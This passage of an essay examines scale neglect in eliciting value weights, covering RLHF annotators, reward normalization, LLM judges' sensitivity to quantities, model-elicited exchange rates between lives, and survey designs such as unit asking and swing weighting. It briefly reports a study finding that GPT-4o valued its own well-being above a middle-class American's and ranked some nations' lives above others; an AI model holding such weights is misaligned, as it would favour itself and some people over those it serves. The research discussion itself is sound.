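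HealthBench then divides the points for each conversation by the maximum available in that conversation and averages the results. A conversation about dry skin therefore counts as much as one about a heart attack. This is harmless in a test that reports how often models meet physicians' standards. But if a developer used the scores as rewards, the physicians' weights would apply only within each conversation, and the formula would determine the trade-offs between conversations. The missing range causes the same problem here as it did with importance weights for apartments.

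### Do annotators neglect scale?

A literature search for direct tests of scale neglect among RLHF annotators found none. Researchers could run a simple test by writing several versions of a prompt in which a mistake would affect 1, 100 or 10,000 people, showing each version to different annotators, and measuring how much their ratings or money amounts differed. The closest existing work shows that harm ratings depend on who is harmed, but it doesn't test whether they depend on how many people are harmed. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), 79% of annotators rated images as more harmful to others than to themselves.

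The evidence for scale neglect in RLHF is indirect and comes from surveys and experiments with people who weren't annotators. Annotators probably neglect scale too, because they usually judge one prompt at a time. But they may have training, written guidelines and experience with thousands of other prompts, any of which might make them more sensitive to numbers. And many ordinary prompts, such as a request to rewrite an email, involve no important numbers.

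Instructions could affect how annotators treat quantity, but the published ones give little help with it. Whitfill and Slocum explain what willingness to pay means but don't mention how many people an answer might affect. Li and colleagues told annotators to place each prompt between the two anchors according to their own values. An annotator could follow either set of instructions carefully and still ignore the difference between 10 victims and 10,000.

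The usual quality checks wouldn't catch an annotator who ignores scale, because someone who always gives 80 to a poisoning, whether it has 10 victims or 10,000, is consistent. Checking for consistency is still worthwhile, since it can change the results a lot. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels on value-laden questions record opinions that people made up on the spot or didn't have at all. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100.

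Accuracy on held-out labels wouldn't reveal the problem either. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators didn't notice when experimenters swapped their recorded choices, and that reward models learned the resulting errors without visibly changing on standard quality measures. If annotators neglect scale in both the training and test labels, a reward model that also neglects scale will score well.

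### Putting magnitude into words

Besides collecting labels, developers write documents that describe how a model should behave, and they can state there that severity and the number of people affected matter. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes both among the considerations for judging a risky request, along with how reversible the harm would be.

The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message. It says some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others. This comes close to a value weight, because refusing denies the other 999,999 people whatever they would have gained and so makes sense only if the harm outweighs about a million ordinary benefits. A rating from 0 to 100 in whole points could not express that ratio, nor could any realistic amount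 of agreement between annotators.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), already gave preventing "serious harm" as an aim. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values, one of which is minimizing harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Accounting for consequences would naturally include counting the people affected, but the summary gives no exchange rate. A firm boundary removes the need for one, as when some Kenyan respondents refused to trade a child's life for any number of cash transfers.

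Examples in a document could supply what its general words leave out, if the examples are difficult enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the five values often conflict and complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers. Such examples, like the easy pairs of kidney patients, reveal little about the weights. A more informative example would compare a moderate harm to many people with a severe harm to a few, then vary the numbers until the right answer changed.

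Severity can also enter training through a rule. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the training of GPT-5 in 2025, in which answers that break safety policy receive a penalty that is larger for more severe violations. The reward therefore depends on severity without relying on how many annotators agree. OpenAI chooses the sizes of the penalties, so they are an outside normalization unless they come from people's judgments about how bad the violations are.

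Written guidance is probably the easiest way to stop a model from overlooking numbers altogether, but it doesn't settle how much the numbers should count. An instruction to consider how many people a mistake would affect is compatible with an elasticity of either 1 or 0.1, so the annotator or other language model applying it has to choose between them.

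## Do AI judges respond to scale better than people?

Language models now make many of the judgments that human annotators used to make, both for training other models and for evaluating them. In one experiment in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a model played six American citizens voting on each of more than 12,000 pairs of outcomes, and no humans voted. The researchers trained a smaller model on most of the votes, and its agreement with the majority on the remaining pairs rose from 73% to 91%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used a panel of three models to compare 8,400 pairs of written pieces for an evaluation.

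Model judges could make up for scale neglect in human labels if they give numbers their proper weight. If they neglect scale too, they will reproduce the problem in far more labels than people could write.

### Rating sums of money

The most detailed evidence comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), which tested nine chat models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, and one base model, which had learned only to continue text. In a gambling task, each model rated how it would feel about winning or losing a stated sum by picking one of two shapes, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). The 20 sums ranged from £0.20 to £12. In a stock-trading task, the model rated how it would feel on discovering that it owned a stock that had just risen or fallen by between 0.2% and 12%.

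Marks and Vollberg asked models for the ratings in three ways: one outcome per prompt, one outcome per prompt with the model's own earlier ratings shown, and all the outcomes in one list. Only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano did both tasks in all three ways.

When the nine chat models rated each sum in its own prompt, the exponent $b$ in $R=a\,q^b$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The base model's exponent was about 0.07. The external comparisons of people's offers for birds, wilderness and coastline gave exponents from 0.02 to 0.44. The models' ratings therefore responded about as weakly to scale as people's offers did, although the goods and the questions were very different.

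| What the model saw | Kimi K2.5, gambling | GPT-5 nano, gambling | Both models, stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 0.17 to 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| One outcome and its earlier ratings | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.45 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| All outcomes in a list | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

When Kimi K2.5 rates wins in separate prompts, the curve fitted to its answers rises from about 13 for 20 pence to about 30 for £12. When it rates them in a list, the curve rises from about 1 to about 50.

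Marks and Vollberg stress that the ratings, which show how a model translates outcomes into emotional terms, are not evidence that models feel anything. A flat curve may even be the right answer to this question, since few people would be 60 times as happy to win £12 as to win 20 pence. But an analyst who used such ratings to derive value weights would have the same problem as with the bird survey.

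People also respond more to numbers in joint evaluation, a parallel that Marks and Vollberg point out. But with a list, the model may simply be spreading its answers over the range it sees. The rating scale stops at 50, and the largest sum on the list gets about 50. If so, £12 would get only about half a point on a list that ran up to £1,200. Marks and Vollberg acknowledge that answering with a list of numbers could encourage this. It can't be the whole explanation, because ratings also became more proportional when the model gave them one at a time with its earlier ratings in view.

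Spreading the answers does no harm if everything is on the same list. But if a model rates deer on one list and injuries on another, and both sets of ratings reach 50, the exchange rate between deer and injuries depends on the largest quantity on each list. This is min-max normalization again, and whoever writes the lists determines the rate by choosing those quantities.

Eight of the nine chat models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses when the two were shown separately. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £6 to £12 about 50 points, but losses of the same size about −25. A judge like this would give benefits about twice the weight of equal harms. In the two models that also made comparisons, the difference shrank, vanished or reversed, depending on the model and the task.

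### Choosing between sums of money

In a separate task, the models chose between a guaranteed sum and a 50% chance of a larger one. Five of the nine chat models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher than the guaranteed sum, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. Two others followed expected value less closely. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles with the lower expected value, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected most gambles regardless of expected value.

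Kimi K2.5, one of the five, would have chosen 50 pence for certain over an even chance of £12 if it had followed its separate ratings. Marks and Vollberg found no reliable evidence that the models' ratings explained their choices better than the sums of money did.

This is encouraging for pairwise judgments, but money is an easy test. A model that can multiply and compare two numbers will follow expected value, because both options are already in pounds. Choosing between deer and injuries also requires a value weight, which the model can't get from arithmetic alone.

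### From choices to exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues tried to find such weights. They gave models two descriptions of the world, asked which they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome. Like Bradley–Terry, their statistical model uses the consistency of choices to estimate how far apart two outcomes are. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

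To compare different kinds of lives, they used outcomes such as saving a certain number of people from a given country. For each group $X$, they fitted a logarithmic curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people, $N$:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

On this curve, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The exchange rate between two groups comes from finding the numbers at which their utilities are equal:

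$$\frac{N_Y}{N_X}=e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a_Y}\;N_X^{\,a_X/a_Y-1}$$

If both groups have the same slope $a$, the second factor disappears and the rate is the same at every quantity. As in a matching question, the flattening affects both sides equally and cancels out. But if the slope for $X$ is 20% steeper than for $Y$, the rate is four times as high at 1,000 lives as at one, so a single figure is misleading.

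Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also found that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Logarithmic curves fitted GPT-4o's utilities closely in the example they show. They excluded any group whose utilities were too far from the curve, so the published exchange rates cover only groups whose utilities were approximately logarithmic.

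Even when the curve fits, it is so flat that small errors in utility become large errors in the value weight. In Zhou and Ackerman's figures for Kimi K2.5, saving 60 humans has a utility of 2.36, saving 2 humans 1.82 and saving 60 African elephants 1.79. A logarithmic curve through the two human figures implies that a human is worth about 36 elephants. If the utility of saving the elephants had been 1.68 instead, a human would be worth about 72. That difference of 0.11 is only about 2% of the full range of utilities in the experiment, which was more than 4.6.

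### Do models notice larger numbers of lives?

Zhou and Ackerman repeated the elicitation on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. Saving more people of the same religion or nationality, or more animals of the same species, nearly always had a higher utility, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998 between the number saved and utility. Models would therefore easily pass an ordinary scope test when they make pairwise choices.

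But a rank correlation depends only on the order, so it would be perfect even if 200,000 birds were worth just 1% more than 2,000. Measuring how far apart the utilities are requires comparisons with other outcomes, such as saving humans.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the utilities affect what models do. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its writing won a competition. Pieces written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat pieces written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do its best raised the figure to 76.8%. This undermines the idea that GPT-4o has a goal of saving Japanese people before Americans. It is less reassuring about model judges, because training on a judge's answers passes on the weights in them whether or not the judge acts on those weights elsewhere.

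### How the question changes the rate

The exchange rates also depend on which answers the model can give. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o valued lives from different countries equally when it compared them on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. Without the midpoint, it ranked lives from some countries above lives from others.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a model with no preference often picks "A" every time, or "B" every time, and that averaging over both orders of the options turns this into an even split. A forced choice therefore needn't create a preference where there is none. But it can reveal a slight leaning that a neutral option would hide, and the flat curve can turn that leaning into a ratio of ten to one. On the other hand, a model may choose the neutral option because it has learned that this is the acceptable answer. So it isn't obvious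 that either format shows the model's real weights.

The original question is also ambiguous. It asks which state of the world the model would prefer, without saying that the people in the other option will die. A model could treat the two options as pieces of news and pick the more welcome one, rather than decide whom to save. Arctotherium's later analysis, *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, uses a similar method, so it is open to similar objections.

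The task a model is working on also affects how much it values one outcome relative to another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices in five contexts: with no stated purpose, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But when the researchers set the utility of "no change" at zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's, the highest ratio across the five contexts was typically 2.47 times the lowest. For the value of a human life in money, the highest was 1.89 times the lowest. Human life and animals were among the least stable topics.

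These are ratios of utilities, so they aren't directly comparable with the number of American lives that equal one Japanese life. On a logarithmic curve, the same change in utility could produce a much larger change in the number of lives. Trhlik and colleagues also found that asking with no stated purpose gave results unlike those in most other contexts, so it can't serve as a neutral baseline, although earlier studies used it as one.

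Even questions that ask directly for dollar values may not give a single answer. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that no single set of dollar values for flights, apartments and hotel rooms can account for a model's average answers to different types of question. Consistent answers wouldn't have proved the values right, since a model can be consistently wrong about what a person wants.

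### Small additions that reverse a verdict

The opposite of scale neglect is changing a judgment when the quantity stays the same. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models for this. It started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. It then made small changes to the dilemmas without changing the number of people or the main outcomes. Some changes spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, some described the victims' suffering vividly, and some replaced strangers with family members.

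Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. In some dilemmas, adding a few words about sleepless nights and anxiety reversed the verdict. Models that were strict about rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

A survey of 132 people found shifts of a similar size. People's shifts were largest when the victim was a relative, while most models' shifts were largest when the text spelled out the benefit. A model judge therefore wouldn't reliably cancel out or copy human sensitivity to wording.

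Models do respond to the number of lives in written dilemmas. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied how many people an action would save and how many it would sacrifice. Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would save one person for every ten it killed, and 60% of the time when it would save ten for every one. The response was clear, but a hundredfold change in the ratio moved the probability by only 50 points, while a phrase could move other models by 15. When the dilemma was shown as a picture, models often responded less to the numbers. A caption describing the scene had little effect, so the picture itself seems to have caused the weaker response.

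A model can have good reason to reverse its choice when a prompt changes. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, found that minor changes to a prompt often flipped a model's choice. In one example, a self-driving car can avoid five pedestrians by swerving into one other person in one version, or two in another. Someone could sensibly accept the first trade and reject the second, so a model that changes its answer here may be responding to scale as it should. A change caused by a mention of anxiety in the prompt is much harder to defend.

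### Could a model correct people's answers?

None of these experiments repeated the bird survey with a model, by asking about 2,000 birds in one prompt and 200,000 in another. But every model gave flat ratings to sums of money when it saw one sum at a time, and a judge that scores one answer at a time is in a similar position. Replacing annotators with such a judge would therefore probably not remove scale neglect. Asking the judge thousands of times wouldn't help either, because it would tend to make the same error each time.

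Model judges seem more useful for checking human labels than for replacing them. Since they almost always rank a larger rescue above a smaller one of the same kind, they could flag cases where annotators gave the same score to a mistake affecting 10 patients and one affecting 10,000. A person could then compare the two cases and decide how much the difference in numbers matters, so the model would only need to detect it.

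Letting the model decide how much scale matters is harder to justify. A model that rates a list in exact proportion to the numbers treats every unit as equally valuable, and the people it stands in for may disagree. The Canadians who valued ten remote parks hardly more than four may really have seen little extra value in the other six. Unless the proportions come from people's own judgments, they are an outside normalization, whether a language model or a formula produces them.

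The resulting weights would also depend on the prompt. The highway board's break-even weight was 80 deer per injury. If a model's weight varied between contexts by the typical factor of 2.47, it might be 60 in a school essay, which would favor the wildlife underpass, and 148 in a news article, which would favor the crash barrier.

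## Which ways of asking make answers follow scale?

People's value weights vary with the question, much as a language model's vary with the prompt, so an interviewer can try to choose a question that gets people to take the numbers into account. Several designs might do this, in addition to side-by-side comparisons and matching questions.

| Design | What the respondent sees | What the interviewer records |
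|---|---|---|
| Unit asking | A question about one member of a group, then one about the whole group | An amount for one and an amount for all |
| Visual aids | Maps, pictures or film of each quantity | An amount or a choice for each quantity |
| Swing weighting | The worst and best level of each value at stake | How much each move from worst to best matters |
| Reference case | One case that already has a number | A number for every other case |
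| Budget division | A fixed sum and a list of programs | Each program's share |

If answers vary more with quantity, people may have thought about the number, or they may have guessed from the layout that a bigger answer was expected. Someone who offers $10 to help one child and then sees a question about 20 children can tell that the second answer should be larger without having any view on how much larger. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to keep the layout and change the quantity, because people who are thinking about the number should respond differently to 20 children and to 2,000.

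### One child, then twenty

*Unit Asking* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) proposed an almost free way to raise donations, which is to ask people how much they would give for one recipient before asking how much they would give for the whole group. In one study, a kindergarten principal wanted to buy Christmas gifts for 20 children from low-income families. People who first said how much they would hypothetically give for one child gave considerably more for all 20 than people who were asked only about the group. The researchers' explanation is that people ignore the number at first but try to be consistent once they have valued a single child.

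*A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations* (Simmons, 2013) reports that in the original study, people asked only about one child offered about $15 and people asked only about 20 offered about $18, which gives an exponent $b$ of about 0.06. Simmons replicated the study twice. Valuing one child first raised donations by 0.88 standard deviations in the original study, by 0.24 in one replication, which could have been chance, and by 0.48 in a larger replication that used the original materials. In both replications, people who saw only one of the two questions already offered more for 20 children than for one, so there was less scale neglect to correct.

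*Unit Asking* compared two ways of asking about the same group of 20 children, so it didn't test whether donations depend on the number of children. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) reports four donation studies that varied the size of the group, with 2,045 people in total. It found no evidence that people offered more to larger groups. Valuing one person first produced a single boost in donations. A longer version, in which people valued more and more individuals until they reached the whole group, raised the amounts further in three of the four studies, but it didn't make donations depend on the group's size either.

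In the formula $R=a\,q^b$, unit asking therefore seems to raise $a$ and leave $b$ unchanged. Suppose it doubles every offer. If an interviewer uses it for both deer and injuries, the doubling cancels out and the value weight stays the same. If the interviewer uses it only for injuries, each injury seems to be worth twice as many deer. In both cases the weight still depends on how many deer and injuries the interviewer asked about.

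The donors seem to have learned little from the layout except that the second answer should be bigger. A fifth study, with 537 people, used contingent valuation instead of donations, and the answers responded to scale with every way of asking. One possible reason is that donors decide what they can decently give, which needn't depend on the size of the need, while a valuation question directs attention to what the program achieves. If so, what the question asks for may matter more than whether people start with one child.

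### The Amazon on film

The difference between 20% and 50% of the Amazon rainforest is hard to picture, so film might help. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) tested this on 246 people in London, most of them students. About half explored the forest for nine minutes through a virtual reality headset, in a room at 32°C that smelled of wet soil. The rest watched the same material as a video on a tablet. Both versions ended with a satellite map that zoomed to show the area protected by each of two conservation programs. Everyone then said how much they would give to each program.

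| Format | Mean offer for 20% | Mean offer for 50% | Chung's elasticity | Exponent $b$ from the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | £7.20 | £12.76 | 0.588 | 0.62 |
| Video | £6.27 | £10.49 | 0.576 | 0.56 |

Chung's elasticities differ a little from the exponents because they use the midpoint formula and come from a statistical model. By either measure, answers responded to scale much more strongly than in the bird survey or the Norwegian oil-spill survey. The two formats did not differ significantly, so Chung sensibly recommends video, which costs far less.

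The experiment doesn't show that video works better than words, because no group read a plain description. Everyone also saw both programs before naming an amount, which usually leads people to offer more for the larger one. A sentence that mentioned 20% and 50% might have worked as well as the video.

Chung describes an earlier experiment that did include text. In a 2017 study of preferences about coastal erosion in New Zealand, Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh compared computer-generated video with text and still images. People who saw the video were slightly more sensitive to the scale of dune restoration, but not to the length of a seawall. Chung suggests that differences in the dunes were easier to see. This is modest evidence that a picture helps people respond to scale when they can see the quantity in it.

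Half of Chung's participants could make real donations to the conservation charity WWF, and one of the two amounts each person offered was chosen at random as binding. They offered about a fifth as much as people who answered hypothetically. But the elasticities were similar, at 0.53 to 0.58 for real offers and 0.62 to 0.64 for hypothetical ones. Exaggeration seems to have multiplied the hypothetical offers by a roughly constant factor, much as unit asking does.

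Among people who wore the headset, those who felt most strongly that they were in the rainforest responded most to the area protected. Chung estimates an elasticity of 0.01 at the lowest level of this feeling and 0.75 at the highest. Responses to area did not differ significantly by how emotionally moved people were. The link with immersion could mean that a vivid sense of place helps people grasp size, but it could also mean that more attentive people felt more immersed and looked more closely at the map.

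The design of a map can also affect answers. Chung's map changed its zoom with the size of the program to help people tell the two programs apart. Zooming in until each protected area filled the screen would have made 20% and 50% look equally large. To find out whether people were responding to area or only to which area was larger, a researcher could show another group 20% and 80%. With an exponent of 0.56, the offer for 80% should be about 2.2 times the offer for 20%. If it were still about 1.7 times, as it was for 50%, the actual areas would have had little effect on the offers.

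### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, people judge how much it matters to move from the worst to the best level of a stated range, rather than how important deer and drivers are in general. Suppose the highway board is comparing projects that save between 0 and 400 deer, prevent between 0 and 5 injuries, and cost between $1 million and $2 million. The interviewer asks a board member to imagine a project that is worst in all three respects and to pick which one they would move to its best level first.

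The member chooses to prevent the 5 injuries, so that swing gets 100 points. The member then rates the other swings against it, giving 80 points to saving the 400 deer and 50 to saving the $1 million.

| Swing | Points | Points per unit | Worth as much as one injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries prevented, from 0 to 5 | 100 | 20 per injury | 1 injury |
| Deer saved, from 0 to 400 | 80 | 0.2 per deer | 100 deer |
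| Cost, from $2 million to $1 million | 50 | 5 per $100,000 | $400,000 |

The board can now score any project within these ranges. A project that saves 300 deer, prevents 2 injuries and costs $1.5 million gets 60 + 40 + 25 = 125 points. One that saves 100 deer, prevents 4 injuries and costs $1.8 million gets 20 + 80 + 10 = 110 points.

To check whether the member took the amounts into account, the interviewer can change a range and ask again. Suppose the best project for wildlife would now save 1,200 deer. That swing is three times as large as before, so it should get 240 points for every 100 that injuries get. If the member gives it 160, they have adjusted only partly, and the weight rises from 100 deer per injury to 150. If they still give it 80, they have ignored the change, and the weight rises to 300.

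In Fischer's experiment, people adjusted their swing weights fairly well, though not fully, when the range changed. A swing question gives little hint of how many points the answer should be, so they were probably thinking about the amounts.

The method still treats every deer as equally valuable, which the respondent may not accept. The interviewer can test this by asking separately about the move from 0 to 200 deer and the move from 200 to 400. Very unequal swings are also awkward to express. Someone who thinks preventing the injuries matters 1,000 times as much as saving the deer would have to give the deer a tenth of a point.

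### A reference case with a fixed number

A shared reference case gives every respondent the same unit. An interviewer might say that preventing one broken leg counts as 10, then ask people to value everything else relative to that, with no upper limit. This should help with the problem in the punitive-damages experiment, where jurors had very different ideas of what counted as a large award.

Giving respondents one reference case, such as preventing one broken leg counts as 10, doesn't help with scale neglect, because it fixes the unit but not how quickly answers should grow. A respondent can still give 40 to saving 400 deer and 44 to saving 40,000. The interviewer could add a second reference case, in which preventing 100 broken legs counts as 1,000. Answers might then follow scale, but only because the interviewer had shown people that 100 times as many injuries should get 100 times as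 many points.

The effect of the reference case's size also needs testing. In the 1979 experiment on types of death, people ignored that size, and an interviewer who used only one reference case would not have noticed.

Other comparison figures can also change answers a great deal. Johnson and Finkel (2022), in *Information effects on lay tradeoffs between national regulatory costs and benefits*, asked Americans to make national trade-offs, such as what cost would justify a regulation that prolongs 100 lives, or how many lives a regulation would have to prolong to justify a cost of $1 billion. They then compared the regulation's costs and benefits with higher and lower real-life figures, restated large numbers in smaller, more familiar terms, and described how widely the costs would be spread. With this information, the average value of prolonging one life rose from $4.5 million to $13.8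 million.

This shows that context matters, but not that it made the answers more accurate or more sensitive to scale. Restating $1 billion as about $3 per American helps people understand the sum. A list of real costs and benefits also helps, but it may suggest what society normally considers reasonable. In an earlier survey by Johnson and Finkel, telling people what value federal agencies place on a life had no significant effect on their answers, so people don't copy every figure they see.

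Johnson and Finkel also examined answers that implied a life was worth less than $10,000 or more than $1 billion. The most common explanations were inattention, strong attitudes about regulation and difficulty in turning a value into an answer. Better context could help people who had that difficulty, but it is unlikely to change the answers of people who oppose regulation on principle.

### Dividing a fixed budget

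Dividing a fixed budget makes the tradeoff explicit, because money spent on deer can't be spent on drivers, but the shares people choose are not value weights. Suppose a board member has $10 million, and each million can either save 100 deer or prevent 2 injuries. If she values preventing an injury more than saving 50 deer, she should spend everything on preventing injuries, and if she values it less, she should spend everything on deer. Her answer shows only whether her weight is above or below 50. If her weight is constant, she has no reason to split the money unless that weight is exactly 50.

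Dividing the money makes more sense if each additional million does less good. Suppose spending $x$ million on underpasses saves $200\sqrt{x}$ deer, and spending $y$ million on barriers prevents $4\sqrt{y}$ injuries. The best division is the one where the last dollar does equal good in both programs, so the member's weight, in deer per injury, is

$$W=\frac{100/\sqrt{x}}{2/\sqrt{y}}=50\sqrt{\frac{y}{x}}$$

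A member who spends $2 million on underpasses and $8 million on barriers has a weight of 100, while one who spends $5 million on each has a weight of 50. But people may split the money evenly because it seems fair or saves effort. In that case, the weight of 50 comes entirely from the analyst's estimates of what the programs achieve.

The interviewer can test for this by doubling the number of deer that each sum would save. A member with a weight of 100 should then raise spending on underpasses from $2 million to $5 million. A member who keeps the original division has ignored the new number.

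The list of programs can matter just as much. For example, people assigned far less money to protecting Alaska from oil spills when it was one item in a broader environmental budget than when they valued it on its own.

### When does a question teach the answer?

Interviewers could also train people to answer the way the analysis assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple driving game. The vehicle loses a point for every move and gains one for every coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then chose one short route from each pair they were shown.

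Developers usually assume that people prefer the route that earns more points. People may instead judge by regret, which measures how far a route falls short of the best possible play. Suppose a vehicle starts 10 moves from its destination. On one route it drives 3 moves away and collects 2 coins, for a total of −1. On the other it drives 3 moves toward the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. The coin route has earned more points so far, but it leaves the vehicle 13 moves from its destination instead of 7. If the vehicle then drives straight there, it will finish with 36 points, compared with 40 on the direct route. Someone who judges by regret therefore prefers the direct route.

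Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people toward judging routes by points or by regret. When the screen showed one of these numbers for each route, people's choices moved toward that standard, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate one of the numbers, with practice and feedback, also worked for both standards. Changing only the wording of the question had a smaller effect. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" made people judge somewhat more by points, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference.

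The training and wording experiments had only 9 or 10 people in each group, so the details may not hold up. In one follow-up, people trained on the driving game then judged routes in a spaceship game. Those who had learned to count points still did so more than untrained people, but those who had learned to calculate regret were no closer to judging by regret than untrained people were. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then a new game was tiring. Untrained people also judged largely by regret already, which left less room for improvement.

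People who followed a standard more closely didn't always give more useful answers. In the original game, people trained to count points followed that standard closely, but the researchers recovered the game's rewards less well from their choices than from those of untrained people.

The aim was to change how people express what they want without changing what they want. That distinction is clear in the game, because everyone learned the same rewards beforehand, but much less clear for birds. If training makes a person's offers proportional to the number of birds, we can't tell from the offers alone whether it corrected how the person turns value into dollars or changed how much they value additional birds.

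Training also worked in both directions, which is worrying. An interviewer could probably train one group to count every bird equally and another to give each additional bird less weight. Both groups might then give very consistent answers, but the answers wouldn't reveal what people thought before the training.

A prompt clarifies a value when it gives people information they can use whatever their values are. An interviewer can point out that 200,000 birds is 100 times as many as 2,000, and a respondent can still decide that the extra birds matter little. An interviewer who says "Remember that every bird counts equally" makes that decision for the respondent. Many prompts are somewhere in between. Asking "How much would you pay per bird?" gives no instruction, but it assumes that each bird has a price. The Canadians who valued ten parks hardly more than four might not accept that assumption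 about parks. Even a plain fact can push people one way, since 200,000 birds sounds like a lot and 2% of the birds in the flyway does not.

Researchers can test whether a new layout hints that any bigger number calls for a bigger answer by including a question whose answer has good reason not to change. For example, they can ask how outrageous a company's behavior was while varying only the severity of the harm. If people's outrage rose with the harm under the new layout, they would probably be responding to the hint.

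The interviewer can also show respondents their answers from before and after the prompt and ask why the answers changed. Someone who says "I hadn't realized it was a hundred times as many" has probably considered the number, while someone who says "I thought the second answer was supposed to be higher" was giving the answer they thought the questionnaire called for, rather than reporting how much they value the birds.

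## Can conflicting answers yield weights without an outside normalization?

Some answers will conflict however carefully an interviewer asks. A board member's answers might imply 100 deer per injury in a matching question, 150 in a swing-weighting exercise and 30 when the quantities are larger. An analyst can always settle the conflict by imposing a formula for the units, or can instead look for the weights that best fit the answers and what the person thinks of them. Methods that take the second approach still need some assumption that the answers don't supply, but several of these assumptions are easier to accept than a formula for the units.

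### What the formulas do to a weight

Min-max normalization rescales each value function so that its worst option gets 0 and its best option gets 1:

$$\hat u=\frac{u-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}$$

Variance normalization divides each function by its standard deviation, a measure of how far the options' values typically lie from their average, so that every function has the same spread. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare these formulas with several others. They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but suggest, more speculatively, that a government could use the same formulas to combine human welfare with environmental value.

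Suppose the highway board's options prevent between 0 and 10 injuries and save between 0 and 100 deer. Min-max normalization makes 10 injuries worth as much as 100 deer, so one injury equals 10 deer. If someone then proposes a wildlife reserve that would save 1,000 deer, the range for deer becomes ten times as wide, and one injury equals 100 deer. Before the proposal, saving 50 deer ranked above preventing 2 injuries, which counted as 20 deer. Now the 2 injuries count as 200 deer, so preventing them ranks higher, although nobody has changed how much they value deer or preventing injuries.

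Variance normalization doesn't avoid this. If the options are to do nothing, to prevent 10 injuries or to save 100 deer, one injury again equals 10 deer, and adding the reserve raises this to about 97. Adding a duplicate of the deer project instead, such as an underpass of another color that saves the same 100 deer, raises it to about 11.5. The weight therefore depends on how many versions of a project the engineers draw up. Armstrong points out in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that duplicates don't affect min-max normalization. He considers it a big worry that variance normalization can depend on irrelevant details, such as the color of the ink in a proposal.

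Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalization because they want to give every theory "equal say". A theory that assigns every option the same value has no influence on a decision, so they measure a theory's say by how far its values are from the nearest set of equal values. If they use straight-line distance, equal say means equal variance. But if distance means the largest gap on any single option, the same argument supports min-max normalization.

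They reject min-max normalization mainly because of cases like Sophie's. Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory that forbids all lies. Min-max normalization makes a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

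Equal say is an attractive goal when people or theories disagree and nobody can decide between them, but it's a strange goal for one person's values. A board member who cares much more about drivers than about deer doesn't want the two to have equal influence. The analyst could multiply each function by how strongly the member feels, but the exchange rate between drivers and deer would still change whenever someone added an option.

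One remedy is to normalize over every option a person might ever face, giving each the probability it had before the person learned anything. A single new proposal would then hardly affect the weights. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor this approach, partly because normalizing each decision separately can lead to preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But they admit that the rule is hard to apply, since people rarely know where an option falls among all possible options.

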